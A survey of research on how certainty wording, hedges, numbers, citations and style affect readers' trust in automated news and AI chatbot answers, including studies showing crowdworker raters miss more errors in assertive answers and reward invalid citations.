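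In one comparison, participants read two experts' election forecasts, one plain and one described as certain, and chose the expert they thought more likely to be right. When the wording was "it is certain", 70% chose the expert who mentioned certainty. In a later study with different participants, the wording was "I am certain", and 42% chose that expert. In a similar comparison of sea-level forecasts, 66% found the "certain" scientist more trustworthy with the impersonal wording, and 41% did with the personal wording. But when the claim was about the distance between two towns, 58% thought the plain speaker was more confident, whichever wording the other speaker used.

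Teigen and Juanchich suggest that "I am certain" hints that others might disagree, while "it is certain" implies objectivity and consensus. In another of their studies, 301 people judged what an estimate was based on. In one scene, noises wake a couple at night, and Jack asks Jill for the time. If she said "It is three o'clock", 70% of participants thought she had checked. That fell to 38% for "It is certainly three o'clock" and 28% for "I am certain it is three o'clock". When the estimate was of a drink's strength, the percentages were similar for the plain and impersonal versions (54% and 58%) and much lower for the personal one (21%).

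The plain form matters most for AI answers because the impersonal numeric style normally uses it. If readers treat "A lid reduces gas consumption by 25%" as they treated Jill's answer, many will assume that somebody measured the gas.

The advantage of impersonal wording was smaller when all participants judged a scientist and each saw only one version. In the last of the nine studies, 481 people read a climate scientist's forecast that Australia would be at least 1.5 degrees warmer by 2050. On average they put its likelihood at 74% after "it is certain", 69% after the plain statement and 65% after "I am certain". The order was the same for a forecast about African rainfall, but the differences overall could have been due to chance. In earlier research that Teigen and Juanchich cite, people gave more weight to personal certainty when it came from experts. So the benefit of leaving out "I"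 may depend on who is speaking, and it is unclear whether readers treat a chatbot as an expert or as an acquaintance.

### Personal and impersonal wording in AI answers

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested personal and impersonal hedges on answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Copilot answered four of them correctly. One group saw its answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was personal ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") for one group and impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…") for the other. The answers were otherwise the same. A fourth group saw no AI answers.

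| What participants saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers (agreement by coincidence) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% |

Among the groups with AI help, people who saw first-person hedges accepted wrong answers least often, and they accepted right answers no less often. This breakdown was exploratory, though, and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two hedged groups (73% for personal, 68% for impersonal). Willingness to use the system did differ reliably. On a five-point scale, it was 3.36 among people who saw impersonal hedges, 2.91 among those who saw "I'm not sure", and 3.25 among those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges therefore did not make people less willing to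 use the system, but they may have protected readers less than first-person hedges did.

Participants' explanations of the hedges help account for this. In the impersonal group, 52% attributed the uncertainty to conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41% in the first-person group. In contrast, 7% of the impersonal group and 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations. Agreement with individual answers is consistent with this explanation. In the impersonal group, agreement was 14 percentage points lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, while in the first-person group the gap was 6 points and not reliable. Reading "I'm not sure" seems to have made participants somewhat doubtful of everything the system said, whereas "there is uncertainty" seems to have made them doubt mainly the answer it introduced.

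The findings above concern expressions of doubt. For expressions of confidence, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer after various opening phrases. People relied on it 96% of the time after "I am certain it's" and 92% after "With high certainty it's". The percentages rise in steps of four, which suggests 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap is probably a single judgement. This result does not show the advantage that Teigen and Juanchich found for impersonal certainty.

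Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the pronoun "I" without any mention of certainty. They had 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions to a simulated chatbot, which introduced each answer with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The pronoun had no overall effect on how trustworthy or human the system seemed, or on how accurate people thought its answers were. It did have an effect in two of the five subject areas. With "I", answers about medication seemed more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. Adding a synthetic voice raised accuracy ratings overall.

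Changing one phrase per answer is a weak test of impersonal style, and chatbots rarely call themselves "the system". An answer in the impersonal numeric style would more likely leave out the introduction. Still, with over 2,000 people, a large general effect of "I" should have shown up. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, a related Google paper that used the same two wordings, reports lower trust among Generation Z and no general effect of the first person.

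Later work sometimes overstates this result. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design, cites Cohn and colleagues among its evidence that "I" and emotive language increase credibility and lower perceived risk. Cohn and colleagues did not test emotive language, and they found those benefits of "I" only for medication.

The impersonal numeric style also avoids emotion, and the evidence on how emotion affects trust is mixed. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) studied more than 2,000 exchanges between 115 participants and models that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth affected every impression the experiment measured, including trust and usefulness. Expressions of shared feeling affected how close and human the model seemed, but not how much people trusted it. The paper concludes that trust depends less on warmth than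 on seeming coherent and stable, which is hard to reconcile with its own result for warmth. A cold tone may well reduce trust in a model, even if expressing sympathy wouldn't increase it.

### Dense answers with a clean layout

The study that comes closest to testing the whole style supports the authority account. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, varied the tone, evidence, reasoning and layout of a model's explanations and asked 205 people how far they trusted its answers. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or sympathy, as did citations or statistics compared with an appeal to what the model had learned. The combination especially helped maintain trust in wrong answers. People trusted wrong answers more when the task was hard or they had less formal education, and less when they relied on what they already knew.

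This roughly matches the conditions under which authority should win, where readers expect a question to be difficult and can't check the answer. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found something similar for source references. They raised trust in answers to factual or technical questions, but readers largely ignored them when the question was subjective. Some participants who felt confident in their own knowledge also dismissed or overlooked the explanations that came with an answer.

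Chatbots often present dense material under headings, in bullet points or in tables. The lid answer might become three lines: "Gas consumption: −25%", "Time to boiling: −120 s per litre" and "Mechanism: lower evaporative heat loss". The layout makes each item easy to find but doesn't explain the third.

If the fluency account is right, readers should trust this version more than the same terms in a solid paragraph, because the layout removes one source of difficulty. They should still trust it less than an equally tidy answer in everyday words. If the authority account is right, they should trust it more than the everyday version, because it looks more like an expert's work. The layout would then help mainly by making the answer look like a technical report.

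A rater who only skims might find the dense version both easy to read and expert, because they wouldn't read closely enough to be put off by a phrase like "evaporative heat loss". For a rater who had to explain the answer to somebody else, the dense version would no longer feel easy, and the everyday version should then do better.

Under both accounts, then, a clean layout can help a dense answer, so varying only the layout can't decide between them. Fan and colleagues found that figures, highlights and tables made little difference to trust in most subjects but raised it in mathematics and logic. A decisive experiment would keep the layout clean and replace technical terms with everyday ones in both true and false answers, with some raters in a hurry and others required to use what they read.

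## What readers make of automated news

News organizations published computer-written articles long before chatbots became common. The software usually fills in a template. A journalist or programmer writes sentences for every situation the data might show, and rules choose among them and insert the numbers. A template for share prices might contain "Shares in [company] closed [up/down] [x]% at [price] euros", plus another sentence for days when the price sets a record. *Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020) traces the idea to a 1970 proposal for weather forecasts.

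Automated news articles have much of the impersonal numeric style, being full of figures and showing no author or opinion. Journalists often complain that they sound boring and technical, according to the Tow Center's *For News Consumers*. Journalists also cover the same matches and share prices, so researchers can show readers a dry automated account and a livelier human one of the same event. This makes automated news a natural test of the style, though a looser one than a matched pair, because journalists and programs choose different facts as well as different words. The two accounts also differ in figures, voice and opinion together, so comparing them can't show which of these matters.

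### The label and the text

A reader who sees an automated article with an accurate byline may react to the byline, the text or both. The label effect is the change in ratings when the byline names a computer instead of a journalist and the text stays the same. The text effect, the only one of the two that is relevant to style, is the change in ratings when a program's text replaces a journalist's and the byline stays the same or is missing.

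The first two experiments each measured one effect. In *Robot Reporters or Human Journalists*, Van der Kaa and Krahmer (2014) gave 232 Dutch speakers an automated article about football or share prices, with a byline that named either a computer or a journalist. Ordinary readers found the article equally credible under either byline, but the 64 journalists among the participants trusted the writer more when the byline named a journalist. Everyone read automated text, so the experiment measured only the effect of the byline.

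Also in 2014, Christer Clerwall measured only the effect of the text itself. He gave each of 46 Swedish students one of two reports on an American football game, one by software and one by a journalist, without saying who had written it. The students tended to find the software's report descriptive and boring but objective. They rated it slightly higher for credibility and the journalist's report slightly higher for readability. With so few students, the only reliable difference among the twelve ratings was that the journalist's report was more pleasant to read.

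The comparison may also have been unfair. *Audience reception of news articles made with various levels of automation* (Stalph, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Thurman, 2023) criticizes a study, apparently Clerwall's, for pairing a factual automated report with an opinion piece written by a human. Almost any match report would seem objective beside an opinion piece.

### An experiment that separates the two effects

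Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016), in *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, measured how an article's actual writer and its declared writer each affected readers' ratings. In their experiment, 986 German-speaking participants each rated two articles, one about a second-division football match and one about a German carmaker's shares. Each article had a version written by software from a Fraunhofer research institute and a version taken from a popular sports website or a financial magazine's website. Every participant saw one article with a computer byline and one with a journalist byline, and the bylines were randomly true or false.

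Participants rated the articles on a five-point scale for twelve qualities, which the researchers grouped into credibility, readability and expertise.

| Rating | Text effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Computer's text higher (r = 0.20) | Journalist's byline higher (r = 0.05) |
| Readability | Journalist's text higher (r = 0.27) | Journalist's byline higher (r = 0.11) |
| Expertise | Computer's text higher (r = 0.10) | No reliable difference |

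Measured by r², who actually wrote the text accounts for 4% of the variation in credibility ratings, and the byline for about 0.25%. When the bylines were true, the automated articles scored 3.8 for credibility, a quarter of a point more than the journalists' articles, but only 2.2 for readability, compared with 2.9 for the journalists' articles.

The effect of the text did not depend reliably on the byline. Readers who thought a journalist had written the automated article also tended to find it more credible than the one a journalist had actually written, so the difference must have come from something in the text, not from their opinion of computers.

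The names of the ratings can be misleading. "Readability" combined entertaining, interesting, vivid and well written, so it measured enjoyment more than ease. A dull article can still be easy to follow, so the result doesn't contradict the fluency account, in which readers trust text more when it is easy to read. "Expertise" combined coherent, concise, comprehensive and descriptive, which describe a tidy article more than a knowledgeable author. "Credibility", however, meant accurate, trustworthy, fair and reliable, which is close to what a rater of AI answers has to judge.

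The main weakness is that the comparison uses only four articles. If the two journalists happened to write one-sided or careless pieces, readers would rate the program's articles higher whatever their style. The result went the same way for football and finance, which makes an accident less likely, but two pairs are a small sample of how people and programs write.

### The belief that machines are objective

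Researchers often expect a computer byline to improve readers' opinion of a story because of the "machine heuristic", which S. Shyam Sundar described in 2008. Readers who follow this rule of thumb assume that a machine has no ideology and therefore chooses stories objectively. The idea grew out of a 2001 experiment by Sundar and Clifford Nass, in which people rated news as higher in quality, but not more credible, if they thought a computer had selected it. They believed the computer had chosen the stories, not written them.

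Some experiments support part of the heuristic. In *Machine Authorship In Situ*, the 355 participants found news with a machine byline more objective and felt less emotion reading it, but they thought its writer was less expert. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted them less.

Few researchers had measured whether a computer byline brings the heuristic to mind. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, did so with 820 Americans. They read a report on the weather or the stock market, bylined either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions gave only the data, while others added a contested interpretation, such as crediting President Biden's policies for rising share prices. Participants then said how far they agreed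 that a story by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias.

Average agreement was 2.9 on a seven-point scale, so most people seem to have rejected the idea. The algorithm byline did not reliably increase agreement or make the article seem less biased. It slightly lowered credibility, from 5.24 to 5.04, and the drop was about the same whether or not the article included the interpretation.

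Even that small penalty had little to do with accuracy. Waddell's credibility score averaged ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the article was, and only "authentic" differed reliably between the bylines. A reader can find an algorithm's article less authentic and still believe its numbers.

Many readers also overlook bylines. Waddell told half of the participants who the author was before they read the article, and about 98% of them remembered the author. Of the rest, who had only the byline, no more than 53% did, and the byline had no effect on their credibility ratings. Experiments that rely on a byline alone may underestimate how much readers care about the author. This could partly explain why the label effects in Graefe and colleagues' experiment were so small. It wouldn't affect their result for the text, since readers can respond to a style without noticing who wrote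 it.

The label can also change how readers respond to the text. Tandoc, Yao and Wu (2020), in *Man vs. Machine?*, gave 420 people in Singapore an objective or a non-objective article and attributed it to a journalist, an algorithm or both. Objectivity made the article and its supposed author more credible when the article was attributed to an algorithm, but made no difference to credibility when it was attributed to a journalist.

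This experiment varied one part of the impersonal, number-heavy style, the absence of visible opinion. It bears on chatbots because their users know they are reading a machine's output. An impersonal answer might gain more trust for a chatbot than the same answer would for a person. But readers may simply have rated the algorithm lower for expressing opinions. Readers also found joint authors more credible when the article was not objective, yet found the article itself equally credible either way. One experiment with such an irregular pattern is weak evidence for a general rule.

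### How averages can hide a text effect

Suppose a program's dry text adds 0.3 points to an article's credibility and a computer byline takes 0.3 points away (both numbers are invented). A researcher who compares honestly labelled articles will find no difference between human and automated news. Another who varies only the byline will find that readers prefer articles credited to humans, and a third who removes the bylines will find that readers prefer the program's articles. The three results average to zero, which could be mistaken for evidence that neither the byline nor the style matters.

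Graefe and Bohlken's meta-analysis shows how much such an average can conceal. They combined 12 experiments with 4,473 participants and expressed each difference as Cohen's d:

d = (mean rating of human news − mean rating of automated news) / standard deviation

Overall, readers found human and automated news equally credible (d = 0.0, where a positive d favours human news). But when only the byline varied, they found the journalist more credible than the algorithm (d = 0.5). When articles had honest bylines, readers found the automated ones more credible (d = −0.6), along with their declared authors (d = −0.3). When articles had no byline, readers found human and automated text equally credible (d = 0.0).

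These results are inconsistent if the effects of byline and text simply add up. If readers prefer a human byline and are indifferent to the text, human-written articles should also do better when bylines are accurate, yet they did worse. The most likely reason is that the groups of experiments used different articles. Graefe and Bohlken draw no conclusions from the results for unlabelled articles because those results depend entirely on which articles the researchers chose.

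The estimate of zero effect for text also seems to leave out the most informative experiment, the one by Graefe and colleagues. Graefe and Bohlken counted a comparison as evidence about the text only if the articles had no byline. Every article in that experiment had one, so its text effect of r = 0.20, or a d of about −0.4 on this scale, apparently didn't count.

Graefe and Bohlken report a d of 2.8 for readability in favour of human news, which is hard to believe. If ratings were normally distributed, the average human article would score higher than 99.7% of the ratings given to automated ones. By comparison, Graefe and colleagues' text effect for readability converts to a d of about 0.6. For honestly labelled articles, the reported d is 5.1, though most of the experiments used a five-point scale, on which the largest possible gap is four points. Someone may have entered standard errors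 where the formula needs standard deviations, which would inflate d, but this is a guess. The direction of the readability result agrees with earlier work, but its size is doubtful, and the sizes of the credibility results may be too.

Two later meta-analyses mainly examine the effect of labelling news as AI-written. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments on news supposedly written by machines and found a small negative effect on credibility. Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 results from 31 studies and also found that an AI label had a small negative effect.

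Both reviews checked whether the penalty depended on who had really written the text, and they found different results. Kim, Lee and Park found a larger credibility penalty when humans had written it. Perhaps readers think a dry article suits a machine better than a lively one, which would agree with the experiment in Singapore. But Wang and Huang found that a machine byline hurt general evaluations of the news more when a machine really had written it. Both results may be right, since they concern different ratings. Neither shows whether readers find dry text more credible than lively text.

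### Too many numbers

Stalph and colleagues tried to make the texts more comparable. They collected 12 sets of British local news stories on subjects such as crime, transport and public health. Each set had an automated article, a journalist's edited version of it, and an article a journalist wrote from scratch using the same data, angle and place. The 4,734 participants each read one article, with no byline or logo.

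| Average rating out of 60 | Journalist's article | Edited automated article | Automated article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 46.1 | 43.9 | 42.9 |
| Numbers easy to understand | 44.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 |
| Liking | 33.7 | 33.4 | 32.8 |

Readers found the journalists' articles easier to understand, particularly the numbers, though the gaps were modest, between about a sixth and a third of a standard deviation. Editing the automated articles made no reliable difference. Liking did not differ reliably either, so the results give little support to the common complaint that automated news is dull. The ratings measure how well readers thought they understood the articles, which can differ from how well they actually did.

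Thurman's *Too many numbers and worse word choice* examines why readers found edited automated articles harder to understand. They were less satisfied with how many numbers the articles contained and with the use of rounding, percentages and comparisons. They also found some of the words less accessible and wanted more description to help them picture the story. These problems with numbers and words partly explained the difficulty. The study had 3,135 participants, exactly the number in the journalist and edited groups of Stalph and colleagues' survey, so it almost certainly analyses the same people and does not confirm the result independently.

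Readers differ in how they feel about figures. Press Gazette reports that in interviews before the survey, one person said data made complex things easy to understand, while another said figures "go in one ear and out the other". Some objected to the word "median". In *Number Soup*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Voiklis and colleagues (2024) examined particularly number-dense news passages and found that they were often grammatically complex and assumed knowledge of sophisticated concepts. They also note that journalists rely on numbers because people widely consider them objective.

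The German and British results together suggest that figures make a report seem more reliable but also harder to follow, though no single experiment has shown both effects in the same articles. The British work that measured understanding didn't test whether readers believed the stories, and Graefe and colleagues didn't ask how hard their articles were to follow.

### News from language models

Automated news is a worse test of this style when a language model writes it, because the model can imitate a journalist. For *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues took ten articles on Swiss politics from the public broadcaster. They had ChatGPT rewrite each one without losing information, and write a new article in the broadcaster's style from only the headline and opening summary. Each of 599 people read two excerpts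 of up to 150 words and rated them before learning who had written them. Average credibility was 3.39 for the journalists' articles, 3.37 for the rewritten ones and 3.38 for the new ones.

This text effect is practically zero, but it is weak evidence about dry or numeric writing because the instructions were to match the original style. For the new articles, ChatGPT had to supply everything that was not in the headline or summary, and readers who didn't know this rated its articles as highly as the broadcaster's. However, the experiment defined credibility as being fair, objective and unbiased. An invented detail can be all three, so the ratings don't show that readers thought the details were true.

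Newspaper readers often have only the text itself to judge, with no label telling them that AI was used. The title of *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) indicates that most newspapers that use AI don't say so, and the paper notes that people rarely recognize AI text without cues or experience. An absent label can't influence readers' trust, but the text still can, without their being told that AI was used.

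### Accurate reports and false ones

Nearly all the template-written articles in these experiments reported real scores, prices and statistics. Graefe and Bohlken point out that weather and finance suited automation early on because their data are reliable. The German automated articles may therefore have deserved their extra credibility. A program that copies a score from a database will usually copy it correctly, so readers are usually right to trust a plain match report.

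The template experiments measure how much readers trust a style. To find out whether that trust is unearned, researchers would also have to give readers a dry report and a lively report with the same wrong score, which none of these experiments did.

Some recent work with language models does include false news. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), participants rated true articles and AI-written fake ones about South Africa on a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The fakes averaged 3.37 and the true articles 3.27, so readers' impressions of credibility gave them almost no protection against false news. The fakes were also slightly harder to read and more negative in tone, but the small gap in ratings can't be attributed to any feature of style, because the true and fake articles covered different stories.

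In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people separately whether a human or a machine wrote a news fragment and whether it was real or fake. This avoids treating a true story as misinformation because a machine wrote it. The 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements and could not reliably tell human text from machine text. But about 98% of the fragments came from language models, so probably fewer than 50 judgements were of human text, too few to rule out a modest difference.

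People who said they were familiar with fake news judged more accurately whether a news fragment was real (r = 0.29). Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments, then declined after about 30, as participants tired and increasingly called fragments fake, whether or not they were real.

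## How raters judge confident, technical and well-referenced AI answers

AI answers contain more errors than template-written news, and a rater who overlooks an error may reward the model for making it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether raters overlook more errors when an answer sounds confident or uses technical language. They did not vary how many numbers the answers contained or whether the model called itself "I".

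### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues gave five language models three kinds of task: summarizing a news article, writing a product description and explaining how to do something. They put a style instruction, hidden from raters, before some requests and left the others without one. For assertive answers, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. For cautious answers, they told it to sound uncertain and defensive, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Other instructions asked for either short words and simple language, as if for a child, or long words and technical terms, as if from an expert.

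This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked seven types of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. To estimate how many errors the answers really contained, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The results for factual errors, without the answers in which a model refused the request, were:

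| Style instruction | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed many errors in every style. The gap between the error rates they and the researchers found was widest for assertive answers, at 22 percentage points, and narrowest for cautious ones, at 5. Crowdworkers suspected more errors in cautious answers than in answers with no style instruction, although the cautious answers contained fewer. They suspected fewer in assertive answers, which contained more. The pattern was similar when an answer misreported something in the request, such as a detail of the article it was summarizing. Crowdworkers found such mistakes in 2.6% of assertive answers and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers found them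 in 19.3% and 14.6%.

These percentages are based on few errors. The 300 checked answers were in five styles, which gives about 60 per style, and fewer without the refusals. The researchers' percentages would be consistent with 14 wrong answers out of 57 for the assertive style and 6 out of 48 for the cautious one, so the difference in true error rates could be due to chance. The crowdworkers' leniency towards assertive answers has broader support, because they marked fewer errors in answers that seemed more assertive, whether or not a hidden instruction had shaped those answers.

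Each instruction made the model write a new answer, so the cautious and assertive answers could differ in content as well as tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a cautious answer that included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and described ordinary gin instead, while its assertive answer gave a recipe with quantities. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The errors in assertive answers may therefore have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone. The totals don't show which answers the crowdworkers marked, so the cautious style may have helped them catch real errors or only made them doubt correct statements.

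### Technical wording made no significant difference

Crowdworkers judged 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones to be factually wrong, which was not a significant difference. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers, so the crowdworkers' judgements were, if anything, slightly more accurate when the wording was technical.

This null result matters as much as the result for assertiveness. The instruction asked for technical terms and an expert manner, so if readers believe text because it looks expert, raters should have missed more errors in the complex answers, but they didn't. Looking expert may have little effect on raters who are searching for mistakes, or it may have raised trust while the difficulty of the text lowered it. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It also doesn't establish that technical answers are more accurate, since the gap between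 18.6% and 25.0% is only about four answers.

Complexity did hide repetition from crowdworkers. They found it in 3.2% of complex answers, while the researchers found it in 15.2%. When there was no style instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. People who skim a dense text could easily miss repetition. Complex answers also received slightly higher quality ratings than simple ones, so raters may like technical language without finding it any more believable.

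### Confidence and overall quality

Across the answers, quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Squaring these correlations shows that 46% of the variation in quality ratings is associated with assertiveness and 28% with complexity.

Neither correlation shows that the style caused the higher ratings. Raters may reward a firm tone, but they may also find an answer assertive because it is good. A model that is strong in a subject might also write about it both more firmly and more helpfully. Raters answered the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" under the heading "Persuasiveness", and a reader who likes an answer will probably call it persuasive even if its tone is mild. Simple answers also seemed less assertive, so part of the 0.53 correlation for complexity may reflect assertiveness.

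The hidden instructions are somewhat better evidence of cause. Raters scored assertive answers slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers lowest. But a rater who wanted a description of sloe gin and got one of ordinary gin had good reason to give a low score.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to changing confidence alone. They showed 179 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers were a single sentence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", or the same sentence with "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Others added an explanation. People believed the "sure" answers most and the "not sure" answers least. The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so it gave no real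 information about accuracy. However, the wording was in the first person, which the impersonal numeric style avoids.

### Longer explanations

The same experiment varied length. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The single sentences had about nine words.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The data were 25 times more probable if confidence differed between long and short explanations than if it did not (a Bayes factor of 25). The Bayes factor was over 100 for short explanations compared with single sentences.

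Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, a measure of this ability on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single sentences. In the multiple-choice experiments, most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, and participants overall ended up choosing the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

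The experiment kept the answer the same, but the longer explanations contained more reasons and more checkable claims as well as more words. It therefore can't show whether people responded to the length itself or to the impression that somebody had worked through the problem.

Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers began to repeat themselves.

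### Citations that support nothing

A citation can make an answer look well researched even if nobody opens the source. Researchers can also easily vary citations without changing the rest of the text, so experiments on citations can hold content fixed more strictly than experiments on tone.

In the largest of these studies, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults AI-written search results on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw no references, some saw valid ones, and some saw invalid ones, which were broken or invented. They rated whether the information was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones did. An invented source gives no reason to believe a claim, so that increase was unearned. The increase was larger among people with less education.

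The experiment also tested colour highlighting that marked where the model was more or less confident. The highlighting lowered trust even when it signalled high confidence. Drawing attention to a model's confidence may remind people that the model could be wrong, as with the speakers who said "I am certain".

A smaller experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had a less clear result. Its 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either web pages relevant to the answer or random ones from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could have been due to chance.

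According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but in the paper's analysis that gain was only about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. Citations added 0.39 points, and 0.27 of that was lost when they were random.

Participants also probably didn't notice the random citations often enough to cause that loss. They had to move the mouse over a citation's number to see where it led, and they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. Answers with random citations that participants checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. A drop of that size in one answer out of ten would lower the overall average by 0.06 points, but the observed loss was 0.27. Participants' trust in later answers did not fall after they had checked a random citation. The rest of the loss may be a chance difference between the groups,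 especially since the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings by 303 people as independent. The gain from citations may be due to chance for the same reason. Li and Aral's experiment provides better evidence on whether invalid citations raise trust as much as valid ones.

People also seem to reward irrelevant citations when they use chatbots for their own purposes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on a website where users asked a question, received responses from two anonymous models with web search and chose the better answer. They then estimated how much each feature of an answer contributed to its score, using the same formula that reward models use.

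Answers with more citations tended to get more votes. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Irrelevant citations had nearly the same association with votes as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, where zero would mean no association. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in such analyses, an answer that was one unit ahead in irrelevant citations and otherwise equal would win about 57% of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes.

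These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Users also preferred longer answers, and a thorough answer may have more citations of every kind. The broad "irrelevant" category includes claims that a model inferred from a page or slightly altered, some of which may be true. But together with Li and Aral's experiment, the votes suggest that people often prefer an answer simply because it has citations.

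### Wrong answers in good English

Raters may also weigh polish against accuracy. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, with various deliberate faults. Some answers were fluent but false, including one that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, for stress. Others were correct but contained spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind had versions of about 100 and 50 words.

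The raters were 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts", each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They compared answers two at a time, and Wu and Aji converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. An answer with a 100-point lead should win 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
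| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

By these ratings, crowdworkers would prefer a correct answer to one with several major errors 59% of the time, and experts would do so 83% of the time. When the correct answer was short and the one with major errors was long, crowdworkers would prefer the long answer 58% of the time. Experts would still prefer the short, correct answer 69% of the time.

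Wu and Aji conclude that raters prefer answers with factual errors to answers that are short or ungrammatical. The crowdworkers did, though by small margins. The experts showed this preference clearly only for answers with a single minor error, and they rated correct but ungrammatical answers far above fluent ones with major errors. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, compared with 5,280 in the full set, so small gaps in their ratings mean little.

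### No direct test of exact figures

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only the exact figures in AI answers and measured how much people believed them. The closest, by Fan and colleagues, varied the kind of evidence in an explanation but changed more than the figures.

The minor errors in Wu and Aji's study were mainly invented names and wrong numbers, which could make a false answer more specific than the correct one. Where the correct answer about stress recommended "getting enough sleep", the version with minor errors recommended "sleeping for 10 hours" and meditating with a professional called John Zen. A single minor error lowered an answer's score by just 17 points among crowdworkers and 25 among experts. This may hint that specific figures attract raters, but the raters may also have failed to notice the error or not cared about it.

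Miroyan and colleagues ran one Google model with and without web search on a general chat site and hid the citations. For factual questions, users preferred the version with search. The researchers attribute this to the precise data, dates, names and technical terms that such answers usually contain, but they did not test that explanation. A model that can look things up should also be more accurate, so users may have been right to prefer it.

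Some experiments put numbers next to an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a figure of 85% or 30% beneath a chatbot's response indicates how confident the system is. People may react quite differently to a confidence label like this than to a figure inside the answer, such as "25% less gas".

### Why raters rely on style

Raters have little time. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so the typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the request, which might include a whole news article, read both answers and decide whether each contained any of seven types of error. Crowdworkers who only rated quality earned £0.30 a pair, which at the same hourly rate allows less than a minute and a half. Raters who are paid a fixed amount per pair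 also earn less per hour if they take more care.

Crowdworkers spend more of their time checking facts than checking anything else. The instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia, and a wrong date may take several searches to find, whereas a refusal is obvious at a glance and tone and layout take no effort to judge. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 answers, agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

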